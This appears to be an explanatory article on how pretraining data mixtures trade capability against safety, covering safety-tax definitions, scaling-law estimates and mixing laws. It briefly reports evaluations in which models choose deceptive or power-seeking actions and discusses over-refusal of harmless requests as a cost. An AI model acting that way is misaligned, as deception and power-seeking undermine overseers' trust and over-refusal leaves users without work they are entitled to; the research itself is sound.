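# Trade-offs between capability and safety in the choice of pretraining data mixture

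## Mixture weights, safety outcomes and the idea of a safety tax

The pretraining data mixture of a large language model is the proportion of training text that its developer draws from each source, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Developers mostly choose these proportions to make the model more capable. Some researchers also change the data to make the model safer, by adding text that shows AI systems behaving well, or by removing, rewriting or labelling text that they consider harmful. Training budgets are finite, so text added for safety can take the place of text that would have taught the model something else. Researchers have only recently begun to run controlled experiments to measure how much this substitution reduces capability and how much it improves safety.

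### Training stages and mixture weights

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large and varied body of text. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many developers now add midtraining between these two stages, a shorter stage on a smaller and usually higher-quality mixture. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word "midtraining", on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The term still has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that combines specialised data with general pretraining text.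 *ReMiT* (2026) adds a second criterion, a learning rate that falls quickly to near zero, so that successive updates change the model less and less.

Training stages differ so much in size that a percentage of "the training data" means little unless the stage is specified. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models pretrained on a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained on 100 billion, and then trained on another 50 or 100 billion to handle longer text. One billion tokens of safety text would be about 0.02% of the pretraining data but 1% of the midtraining data.

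Formally, a mixture is a list of weights, one for each source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define it as a vector on the probability simplex, which only means that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to one:

$$w = (w_1, \ldots, w_n), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Each $w_i$ is the probability of sampling from source $i$ during training. A developer may fix the weights before training (static mixing) or change them as it proceeds (dynamic mixing).

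A mixture of 85% web text, 10% code and 5% mathematics has weights $w = (0.85, 0.10, 0.05)$. With a budget of 500 billion tokens, the model trains on 425 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion of code and 25 billion of mathematics. A developer might want 1% of the mixture to be alignment-relevant data, meaning text included to shape how the model behaves, such as stories of AI systems acting well or explanations of why an act is wrong. If the budget stays fixed, the other sources must shrink by 5 billion tokens in total, a loss called displacement. Shrinking them all in proportion gives weights of 84.15%, 9.9%, 4.95% and 1%. Taking all 5 billion from web text gives 84%, 10%, 5% and 1%, which leaves code and mathematics unchanged.

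The developer could instead train for 505 billion tokens. The mixture weights would then change almost as they did in the proportional case, but no source would lose any tokens, and training would take about 1% more computation. Changing the weights therefore does not necessarily displace tokens, although people often conflate the two.

### Adding, removing, rewriting and labelling text

Adding a new source of alignment-relevant data always changes the mixture weights, because its share reduces the combined share of the existing sources.

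The effect of removing harmful text depends on which part of the mixture it came from and what replaces it. If a filter deletes a tenth of the web text in the example mixture and the developer doesn't replace it, the remaining corpus is about 83.6% web, 10.9% code and 5.5% mathematics. If the developer refills the web portion from the surviving web text, the mixture weights don't change, but the model trains on some documents more than once. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* when they filtered out discussion of AI systems. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents, and they resampled from the rest until they had 500 billion tokens again, of which 453.5 billion were unique.

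Rewriting keeps a document in its source but changes what the model learns from it. For example, a hateful forum post might become a discussion of why such posts do harm. The source weights barely change, apart from the effect of small differences in length. Labelling changes the mixture even less, because all the original text stays in the same proportions. The developer marks harmful passages, or acceptable ones, so that the model learns both kinds of text and how to tell them apart, and later asks the model only for the acceptable kind.

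A strict study of mixture weights would cover only the additions and some of the removals. The other methods are also relevant because developers can use them instead. For example, a developer who can get the same safety by rewriting documents in place has less reason to give up tokens of code.

### Measuring capability and safety

Researchers measure capability mainly by held-out loss and benchmark accuracy. Held-out loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text it did not see in training; lower is better. Researchers can compute it separately for each kind of text, since a model may have a low loss on code and a high one on legal documents. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model answers correctly, for instance on school mathematics or general knowledge. It is closer to what users care about but coarser. *Olmo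 3* notes that small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, and that noise makes small differences hard to trust. Its small experiments instead use a measure similar to held-out loss: the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

Safety has no comparable common unit. Five measures recur in work on pretraining data:

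- The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model picks the option labelled misaligned. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such scenarios with the help of another model, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, on subjects such as deception and power-seeking.
- The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies.
- Toxicity is how abusive the model's text is, usually as scored by an automatic classifier. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, who used such a classifier, warn that human annotators often disagree about toxicity and that the labels carry biases about some minorities.
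- Harmful knowledge is what the model knows about dangerous subjects. Researchers test it with questions, just as they test any other knowledge, except that here they hope for a low score.
- Over-refusal is refusing requests that are harmless.

A single safety score would hide conflicts among safety outcomes. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Less extreme cases are common. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT models, which are fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. They also cite earlier work in which detoxification made models worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because the training data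 associated those groups with toxic language.

The measures can diverge even when a developer is trying to improve safety throughout. Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI systems to pretraining and then gave the model ordinary safety post-training, after which its misalignment rate rose slightly. They attribute the rise to a mismatch in subject. The pretraining stories dealt with AI systems that deceive or seek power, whereas the post-training examples dealt mostly with people who misuse a chatbot. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately, and it is a reason to check which measure was used to show any safety gain.

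### Dominance, the Pareto frontier and the safety tax

With several objectives there is usually no best mixture, only mixtures that are better in some respects and worse in others. Suppose $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ are the outcomes of interest, each turned round where necessary so that higher is better. Mixture $w$ dominates mixture $v$ if

$$f_j(w) \ge f_j(v) \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(w) > f_j(v) \text{ for at least one } j$$

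Someone who cares only about these outcomes has no reason to choose a dominated mixture. The available mixtures that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, and along it any gain on one objective comes with a loss on another.

Two models that Tice and colleagues trained illustrate the idea. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and averaged 0.49 on seven capability benchmarks. The model whose pretraining data was about 1% alignment-relevant chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and averaged 0.45. At face value, neither model dominates the other. If the second model had also averaged 0.49, it would have dominated the first on these two measures, and the ordinary mixture would not be on the frontier.

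Which mixtures lie on the frontier also depends on which outcomes are measured. A mixture with higher benchmark accuracy and a lower misalignment rate than another does not dominate it if over-refusal is also measured and turns out to be worse. The frontier depends on which mixtures are compared, too. An experiment with four mixtures can show which of the four are undominated, but a fifth might dominate them all. Computing a frontier over all possible weights requires a model of how outcomes depend on the mixture.

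A safety tax, or alignment tax, is the capability that a model loses because of a safety measure, compared with an otherwise identical model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a difference of scores,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety post-training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A negative value means that the safety measure improved capability.

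The formula suits post-training, where the earlier model already exists and researchers can test it again. When safety text enters during pretraining, there is no earlier model to test, so the comparison needs a second model trained from scratch without that text but otherwise alike. Each full run in the experiments of Tice and colleagues took roughly 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Researchers can also disagree about what "alike" means, since the control can match the treated model in total tokens or in tokens of ordinary text, but not both, as the 505-billion-token example shows.

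### Where the term comes from

*pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an online essay, credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and says that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 page by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add, and a 2020 talk by Christiano. In this early usage, the tax includes developers' time and extra computing as well as lost performance. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, and an aligned system would be useless if the tax were at its maximum.

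Askell and colleagues measured the safety tax by placing fourteen example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each test question and comparing scores with and without them. On Python programming problems, small models did worse with the conversations, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. On a word-prediction test, scores fell slightly at every model size. Ouyang and colleagues then found that reinforcement learning from human feedback also imposed a tax, lowering scores on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. They removed most of the loss by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, an early case of what researchers now call replay.

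Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, later separated performance taxes from development taxes (effort and money) and time-to-deployment taxes (delay) in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He also suggested that refusing legitimate requests may add to the performance tax, which would make over-refusal a matter of both capability and safety.

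For some years the term continued to refer to post-training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which lost some of their reasoning ability when safety training restored their refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even defined the term as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. That is too strong, because Askell and colleagues had already measured gains in large models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more reasonably asks researchers to measure safety and utility together instead of assuming a loss.

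Researchers had found a trade-off of this kind in pretraining data before anyone called it a tax. In a 2021 experiment cited by Ouyang and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues filtered a pretraining corpus and got a model that wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Tice and colleagues explicitly apply the term "safety tax" to pretraining data, and they count the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the tax, along with any loss of capability.

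### What "is there a tax?" can mean

Applied to a data mixture, the question runs together three others that need different experiments.

One question is whether losing the displaced tokens reduces the model's capability. This could happen even if the added text were blank, because a model that uses 1% of its training tokens for other text trains on 1% less ordinary text. Researchers can test for this by training a control model on only the reduced amount of ordinary text. Scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of training data, can also predict the size of the effect.

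Another is whether the added text interferes with other learning. Liu and colleagues give a bound that makes the idea precise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on general pretraining text, that is, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let $h$ be the gradient of the loss on some other text. If the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on the other text, the change $\Delta J$ in its loss on general text satisfies

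$$\Delta J \le \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 \lVert h \rVert^2 - \eta \, (g \cdot h)$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the general loss can change. The product $g \cdot h$ compares the directions in which the two kinds of text push the model. If they agree, a small enough step on the new text also lowers the loss on the old. If they conflict, the bound leaves room for the old loss to rise. Liu and colleagues derived this for post-training, but the inequality holds for a plain gradient step on any text, including alignment-relevant data.

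In their experiments, mixing specialised data into web text sometimes lowered the loss on held-out web text and sometimes raised it. They midtrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text with 12% mathematics mixed in, fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, and measured its loss on held-out web text. The loss was 3.018, better than the 3.134 of a control trained only on web text. With 20% code in place of the mathematics, the loss was 3.158, slightly worse than the control. Stories about AI systems differ from both mathematics and code, so their effect has to be measured separately. A fair control would replace the stories with the same quantity of text in the same style on a neutral subject.

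The last question is whether the finished model scores lower on benchmarks. Developers care most about this, but it is the least useful measure for identifying causes, because the score combines displacement, interference, whatever post-training repaired or made worse, and accidents such as the order of the documents. Tice and colleagues report a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average score for the models with added alignment text. They suggest that their web corpus had been tuned to several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might hurt, and that reshuffling the data may have played a part. They could not afford repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Displacement is unlikely to explain the drop in the run that received alignment text from the start, because they list its pretraining data as 500 billion tokens of web text plus 5 billion of synthetic stories.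 The stories were therefore added to the usual web text and did not replace any of it.

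## What scaling laws predict for displaced tokens

Displacement is the easiest part of a safety tax to estimate in advance, because a scaling law predicts the loss the same model would reach on slightly less text. The simplest estimate assumes that the alignment-relevant data teaches the model nothing it can use elsewhere. This assumption is pessimistic, since even a story about a well-behaved robot helps the model learn to predict English.

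### The loss law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To their final losses they fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, however long it trains. $B/D^{\beta}$, the data term, is the extra loss that comes from limited training, and it is the only one that displacement changes. Returns diminish: with $\beta = 0.28$, doubling the tokens shrinks the data term by only 18%.

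The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with loss in nats (natural-log units). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants fit the data badly. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original figures and repeated the fit, which gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a fitting procedure that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new constants are also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02 on $\beta$ and 1,293 on $B$, but errors in the two partly offset each other because fitting the same losses with a higher $\beta$ requires a larger $B$.

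### One percent of 500 billion tokens

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $D$ tokens and gives a share $s$ of it to text that teaches nothing else. The model then trains on $(1-s)D$ ordinary tokens, and its loss rises by

$$\Delta L = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \left[ (1-s)^{-\beta} - 1 \right]$$

For 500 billion tokens, the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give a data term of 0.218 nats. Losing 1% of the tokens multiplies this term by $0.99^{-0.28} \approx 1.0028$, which adds 0.0006 nats. With the refitted constants, the data term is smaller (0.110 nats) and the multiplier is slightly larger (1.0037), which adds 0.0004 nats.

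| Share of alignment text | Ordinary tokens left | Rise in loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Rise in loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 499.5 billion | 0.00006 nats | 0.00004 nats |
| 1% | 495 billion | 0.0006 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| 5% | 475 billion | 0.0031 nats | 0.0021 nats |
| 20% | 400 billion | 0.0140 nats | 0.0093 nats |

A rise of 0.0006 nats means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token falls by 0.06%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, whose total loss is about 2.1 nats under either set of constants, the rise is 0.02% to 0.03% of the loss. The rise is so small because a 1% cut in tokens raises the data term by only about 0.3% to 0.4%, and the data term is at most about a tenth of the total loss.

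Despite the size of the corrections, the estimates from different constants all lie within a factor of about 1.5 of one another. For a 1% share, the unrounded original exponent gives 0.00055 nats. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to models trained on C4, a corpus of web pages, with $\beta = 0.353$, which gives 0.0004 nats.

The formula is more doubtful for very large models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted run grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, with lower errors in most of its comparisons. A budget of 500 billion tokens is at the upper edge of the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so the table involves little extrapolation in the amount of data. A developer training on many trillions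 of tokens would have to extrapolate much further.

### A check with random tokens

Random noise is the closest experimental counterpart to text from which a model learns nothing. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed randomly generated tokens into a web corpus at proportions of 1%, 5% and 20%. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each version for the same number of steps, so the noise replaced clean text. Loss on clean held-out text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

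For a model of that size trained on about 197 billion tokens, the loss law predicts that loss will rise by 0.11% to 0.15% at 5% noise and by 0.5% to 0.7% at 20%, depending on the constants. The measured increases are somewhat higher but of the same order. The comparison is rough because the law describes training on fresh text, whereas these models went through a corpus of only 8 billion tokens about 25 times. Still, the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained for the same number of steps on clean text, as expected if displacement accounts for part of the gap.

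### Which source gives up the tokens

The calculation so far treats all ordinary text as one pool. In the earlier example mixture (85% web text, 10% code and 5% mathematics), displacing 1% proportionally across the sources reduces mathematics only to 4.95%. Taking the whole 1% from mathematics reduces its share to 4%, a loss of 5 billion of its 25 billion tokens.

Applying the data term to mathematics alone is a questionable shortcut. With $\beta = 0.28$, it implies that losing a fifth of the mathematics multiplies its data term by $0.8^{-0.28} \approx 1.064$, a rise of about 6%, compared with 0.3% under proportional displacement. By the same calculation, taking the tokens from code instead would raise code's data term by 3%, and taking them from web text would raise web text's by 0.33%.

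The average loss would be almost the same whether the displaced tokens all came from mathematics or came proportionally from all sources. Suppose the data term for each source is 0.22 nats, the same as for the pool. Taking all the tokens from mathematics would then raise the loss on mathematics by 0.014 nats, but if mathematics is 5% of the evaluation text, the average would rise by only 0.0007, all of it from mathematics. Taking them proportionally would raise the average by 0.0006, spread across the sources.

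The shortcut has some support from Hoffmann and colleagues, who also trained models on code alone. They found that the best balance between parameters and tokens was close to the one for their full mixture, which suggests that the exponents don't differ drastically between kinds of text. But this evidence doesn't cover training on a mixture, where the shortcut fails because it assumes that the model learns nothing about one source from the others. Suppose a developer relabels the web text as ten equal sources without changing any documents. Applying the formula to each tenth separately makes the data term for web text $10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$ times as large, although the prediction should stay the same because training has not changed.

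Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, reject the shortcut for a related reason. The number of tokens from one source is the total budget times that source's share, so under a fixed budget, changing the number from one source changes the number from at least one other. In their own formula, a data mixing law of the kind the next section describes, the loss on a source is proportional to its share raised to a negative power, which they fit separately for each source. The share then affects the whole loss on that source, including the part that more training cannot remove, so the 6% figure does not hold under this formula.

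The comparison between the two ways of displacing tokens is more robust than the figure itself. For any power law with a small exponent, cutting a source by a fifth raises the loss on it about 22 times as much as cutting it by 1%, since $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.99 \approx 22$. This holds for the loss law and for the formula of Ge and colleagues, whatever their constants. Learning from other sources would partly make up for the missing mathematics tokens, but cutting mathematics could also harm other abilities. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 openly available models and found that a larger share of mathematics was associated with faster improvement on programming tests. A developer who takes tokens from mathematics may therefore lose some coding ability too. These are associations among existing models, although small training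 runs on mixtures chosen from the estimates mostly confirmed the predicted rankings.

### When the cost is zero or negative

Alignment-relevant data usually does teach the model something general. Let $v_i$ be the marginal value of source $i$, meaning the amount by which one more token from it lowers the loss on whatever text the developer cares about. If the developer moves a small number $\delta$ of tokens from an ordinary source to alignment text, the loss changes by approximately

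$$\Delta L \approx \delta \, (v_{\text{displaced}} - v_{\text{alignment}})$$

The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that, at a budget of 500 billion tokens, each billion tokens of ordinary text lowers loss on ordinary text by about 0.00012 nats, so replacing 5 billion of them with alignment text raises loss by 0.0006 nats. The earlier calculation assumed that alignment text does not help predict ordinary text at all. If it is half as useful as ordinary text for this purpose, the increase falls to 0.0003 nats, and if it is equally useful, there is no increase.

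Displacing text improves capability when the replacement is more useful for training, for instance when the developer removes spam or near-duplicates. Even without spam, a mixture may contain too much of one source and too little of another. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens from the same seven sources, that differed only in the weights given to those sources. With the corpus's standard weights, the model scored 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With weights chosen to minimise loss on a small, high-quality dataset, it scored 37%, although its score on a hard science test fell from 43% to 40%. When a standard mixture is that far from the best one, a developer can improve capability by replacing some of its tokens.

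However, such a gain should not count as a benefit of the alignment text, because the developer could have replaced the same spam with more mathematics. The fair comparison is with the best alternative use of those tokens. If the original mixture was the best for capability among all the available mixtures, including those with alignment text, then adding alignment text cannot improve capability. A negative safety tax therefore implies that the original mixture was not optimal for the capability being measured.

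The value of additional alignment text also depends on how much the model has already trained on. The first billion tokens of varied moral explanations might be nearly as useful as ordinary prose, while a tenth billion generated from the same few templates would probably repeat what the model has already learned. The capability loss could then be close to zero when alignment text makes up 0.1% of the mixture and approach the pessimistic figures in the table at 5%.

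### Replacing tokens and adding them

These predictions assume a fixed token budget. A developer who adds the alignment text on top, as Tice and colleagues did, uses more compute instead. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 500 billion tokens require $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and an extra 5 billion tokens add $2.1 \times 10^{20}$.

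We can therefore express displacement in Leike's terms, as extra compute. To keep a share $s$ of alignment text and still train on the original number of ordinary tokens, the developer must lengthen training by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. A share of 0.1% requires 0.1% more compute, 1% requires 1% more, 5% requires 5.3% more and 20% requires 25% more. These figures still assume that the model learns nothing else from the alignment text, but they don't depend on $B$ or $\beta$, so the dispute over those constants doesn't affect them.

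A developer with a fixed compute budget could also add the tokens and make the model about 1% smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raises the term $A/N^{\alpha}$ by about 0.0006 nats under both sets of constants. Displacement raises the predicted loss by the same amount with the original constants, but by only 0.0004 nats with the refitted ones. The refitted law puts the best ratio at around 20 training tokens per parameter, and this model already has about 71, so displacing tokens raises its loss less than shrinking it does.

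Adding tokens still changes the mixture weights, which may have an effect of its own. In the simpler of the two laws that Shukor and colleagues propose, the loss contains a term that depends only on the weights and does not shrink as training gets longer. The increase in loss from displaced tokens does shrink, and under the loss law a 1% share adds only 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats at a budget of 5 trillion tokens. If their formula is right, a developer with a very large budget could make that increase negligible and still have a higher loss because the weights moved away from the best mixture.

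### Interference, order, capacity and benchmarks

Random noise is an unusually mild test of interference. Ru and colleagues explain its small effect by assuming that noise and clean text never share a context, so a model can learn separate predictions for each. Alignment-relevant data is in the same language as the rest of the corpus and often on the same subjects, so what the model learns from it will affect its predictions on other text, for better or worse. These effects could easily exceed the increase in loss from displacing other tokens. When Liu and colleagues mixed mathematics or code into midtraining, the loss on web text changed by 0.116 nats with mathematics and 0.024 nats with code. Both changes are far larger than the 0.0006 nats that the scaling law predicts for a 1% share, although the shares of mathematics and code were much larger than 1%.

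The law also has no variable for the order of the data, so it predicts the same loss whether the developer spreads the alignment text evenly over pretraining or concentrates it in midtraining. Shukor and colleagues likewise assume that the mixture weights stay fixed throughout training.

Limited capacity is a separate problem. A model has a finite number of parameters, so material it memorises from the alignment text may crowd out other knowledge. Ru and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li which found that low-quality data can greatly reduce how much knowledge a model stores. If the alignment text tied up 1% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect would be like making the model 1% smaller, which the loss law suggests would raise the loss by about 0.0006 nats and roughly double the estimate. Nobody knows whether 1% of the tokens would occupy 1% of the parameters,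 or far more or less.

Lower loss does not always mean higher benchmark scores. Ru and colleagues trained classifiers on top of their models for four text-classification tests. With a simple linear classifier, the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%, slightly above the 71.2% of the model trained on clean text, even though its loss was higher. Another model, trained with 5% noise drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, had a lower loss than its counterpart with ordinary random noise but scored 1.4 percentage points worse. That difference disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network.

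The link is weaker still for skills that depend on a particular source. Among the 52 models that Hamidieh and colleagues compared, a law based only on parameters and total tokens explained 41% of the variation on one programming test and 20% on another. Including the composition of the training data raised these figures to 92% and 88%. The total number of displaced tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much coding ability a model will lose, and their sources are a much better one.

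## How a frontier over mixture weights is estimated

To find the true frontier, a developer would have to train a full-size model on every candidate mixture and test each one for capability and safety. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe the choice of weights as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is to choose the weights and the inner problem is to train a model on the resulting mixture, so testing each choice requires a training run. Researchers instead train many small models, fit a formula that predicts an outcome, usually loss, from the weights, and use the formula to search for good mixtures. Estimating a frontier between capability and safety also requires a formula for each safety outcome, which is harder to obtain.

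### Small runs, a fitted predictor and a search

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole procedure on 17 sources from the Pile, a public text collection. They drew 512 random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that sum to one. They based the distribution on how much text each source contained, so that shares could range from 0% to 100% but scarce sources rarely dominated. They then trained a 1-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. All 512 runs together took about 2% of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

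Next they fitted two predictors of the loss on held-out web text. One was a linear regression, in which a percentage point of a given source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. The other, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions between sources. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the averaged mixture. Averaging is a sensible precaution because the mixture ranked first out of a million probably ranks there partly because of prediction error.

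They tested the predictors on mixtures outside the original 512. For models of the original size, the mean squared error was 0.13 for the regression and 0.04 for the trees. For larger models, they checked only the predicted order of the mixtures, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is perfect. Across 64 models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88 for the regression and 0.97 for the trees. The mixture they had chosen in advance also did better than all 64.

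The method depends on an assumption they call rank invariance, that a mixture which beats another in small models also beats it in large ones. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, confirmed that this roughly holds for loss on a single training source. When the target was an average over varied kinds of text, however, larger proxy models trained for longer gave much better results. ("Proxy" is the usual word for a small model that stands in for a large one.)

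Belenki and colleagues also reduced the number of runs. They trained one model on each source alone and averaged the models' next-token probabilities, weighted by the mixture. The loss of this average is a rough forecast of the loss of a model trained on the mixture. Adding this forecast as an input to a regression raised the regression's rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.95, and they could choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model with 25 proxy runs.

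A high rank correlation over very different mixtures doesn't show that a predictor can order similar ones. Among the 64 large models in the RegMix experiment, the best and worst differed by 14.6 percentage points on one word-prediction test. A developer choosing between 0.3% and 1% alignment text is comparing two similar mixtures, and a predictor could order the 64 models almost perfectly but order these two no better than chance.

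### Data mixing laws

A data mixing law replaces the general-purpose regression with a specific formula. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential one:

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on text of kind $i$, and $r_j$ is the mixture weight of source $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and $k_i$ scales the rest. Each $t_{ij}$ measures how source $j$ affects the loss on text of kind $i$, and a more negative value means the source lowers that loss more.

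Because the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ for a given $i$ only rescales $k_i$, so only the differences between sources matter. Moving one percentage point of the mixture from source $a$ to source $b$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $\exp(0.01\,(t_{ib} - t_{ia}))$. Suppose that, for loss on code, $t$ is −3 for code, −0.5 for web text and 0 for alignment text (invented values). Moving one percentage point from code to alignment text then raises the removable part of the loss by 3%, while moving it from web text raises it by only 0.5%.

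The law describes one model size and one training length. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that the law needs another dimension to extrapolate to larger models. Ye and colleagues extend the law by combining it with separate scaling laws for model size and training steps. According to *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less compute, this requires training models of four sizes on 20 mixtures. Ye and colleagues used the combined laws to choose mixture weights for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. It performed about as well as a model trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

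The Chameleon experiments tested the weights from Ye and colleagues on a different corpus, with a model of 684 million parameters. Those weights gave lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the Chameleon weights on scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31) and code, but higher perplexity on books (45.06 against 39.23) and two kinds of web text. Neither set of weights dominates the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ye and colleagues, who had tuned their weights for the Pile.

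Shukor and colleagues put model size and training length into the formula itself. Their additive law is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i\, r_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with a separate set of constants for each kind of text whose loss they want to predict. The terms in $N$ (parameters) and $D$ (tokens) come from the loss law in the previous section, and the mixture affects only the second term. The best weights are therefore the same at every scale. In their joint law, $A$ and $B$ also depend on the weights:

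$$A(r) = \left(\sum_i C_i^A r_i\right)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B(r) = \left(\sum_i C_i^B r_i\right)^{\gamma^B}$$

Under the joint law, a source can help a large model more than a small one, so the best weights change with the training budget. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33.

They fitted both laws to language models of four sizes, from 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 60 mixtures at each size. They then used the laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on four mixtures and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one. The additive law's average error on these larger models was 0.31% of the loss for one web corpus, 1.17% for code and 2.09% for scientific papers. The joint law always fits the small runs at least as well, because it includes the additive law as a special case. On the larger models, its error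 was lower for scientific papers (1.62%) but higher for code (2.51%), which suggests that some of its extra constants were fitted to noise.

These errors are small for choosing among very different mixtures but large for measuring a safety tax. An error of 0.31% on a loss of about 2.1 nats is roughly 0.0065 nats, ten times the increase that the loss law predicts when the model learns nothing from 1% of the tokens. Some of the error would cancel in a comparison of two similar mixtures, since a law that underestimates one will probably underestimate the other, but the average errors alone don't show how much. The method also saves less computation than it seems to, because the runs for fitting took about four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run.

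*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines why methods of this kind perform inconsistently. It shows that existing methods all minimise average loss under some assumed relationship between loss and weights, but set the constants of that relationship inaccurately. Its method re-estimates the constants and adjusts the weights throughout training. This works for loss, which is available at every step, but a developer who tests safety only after post-training has no safety results with which to adjust the weights during pretraining.

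### Predictions at small shares

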